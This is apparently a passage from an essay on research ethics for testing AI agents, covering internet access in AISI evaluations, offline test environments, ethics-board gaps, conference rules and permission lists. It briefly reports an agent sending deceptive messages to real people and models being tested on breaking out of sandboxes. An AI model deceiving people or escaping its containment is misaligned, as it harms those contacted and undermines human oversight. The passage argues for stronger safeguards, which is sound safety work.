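AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Cutting the connection could make a dangerous model look safe. The test also produced an important finding, because AISI had never before seen an agent send deceptive messages to real people.

But the agents needed the connection only to download tools, and they can do that without being able to contact strangers. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Researchers can also get much of a test's realism from copies of public websites, or from companies that have agreed to be targets. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation, and said the company had its strongest models try to break out of them.

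Some agent behaviour will probably appear only on the live internet, so testing there may sometimes be justified. Strangers have no reason to accept a risk to satisfy a researcher's curiosity about what a model would do to them, so testers should limit whom the agent can contact and have someone ready to stop it.

Offline copies of the internet and round-the-clock monitoring cost money, so a university group may have to give up tests that OpenAI can still run. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because outsiders find problems that companies miss. Anthropic might not have discovered its January incident if it hadn't been preparing records for METR.

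The cost of precautions depends on the research. Publishing a permission list costs almost nothing, and a small group can run many useful tests on a machine with no network connection. Precautions become expensive when someone removes a powerful model's safeguards or connects the model to real systems. Governments or funders could pay for shared test facilities for that work, so that researchers wouldn't need a large company's budget or permission.

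### What ethics boards, conferences and funders require

Ethics boards mainly protect the people researchers study. Under the US Common Rule, which federal agencies apply to research they fund, a board reviews projects that collect information about living people by interacting with them, or that use their identifiable private data. A test of a model's hacking ability could fall outside the rule, even if the agent ends up lying to someone.

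This gap existed before agents. In 2021, the maintainers of Linux barred contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board had decided the study was not research on human subjects, but the people who had spent time reviewing the code disagreed.

Conferences and funders ask researchers broader questions about ethics and impact. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to write a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, required papers to discuss ethics for its 2025 meeting. It also expected authors to share their code or justify withholding it, which puts some pressure on researchers who would rather not release an attack tool. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European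 Union's research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. None of these rules specifically required researchers at the time to list an agent's permissions or the harmful effects its controls allowed.

Critics say impact statements change little. Authors usually write them after finishing the work, and reviewers can't test a prediction about society. Reviewers can test a permission list, though, by running the code and seeing whether the agent requests permissions that aren't listed. Conferences that already evaluate code could easily add this check. They can't do much about dangerous tests because they see the paper months after the agent has run. But a funder or an ethics board can ask, before the test begins, what the agent will be able to access and who will monitor it.

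For now, Anthropic's conditions may have more force than any of these rules, because the company can refuse to supply the model. But the conditions don't apply to researchers who use open-weight models, and when Anthropic tests its own models, it is checking its own compliance. Public law may not fill that gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames for the intrusion, because OpenAI never intended to release it.
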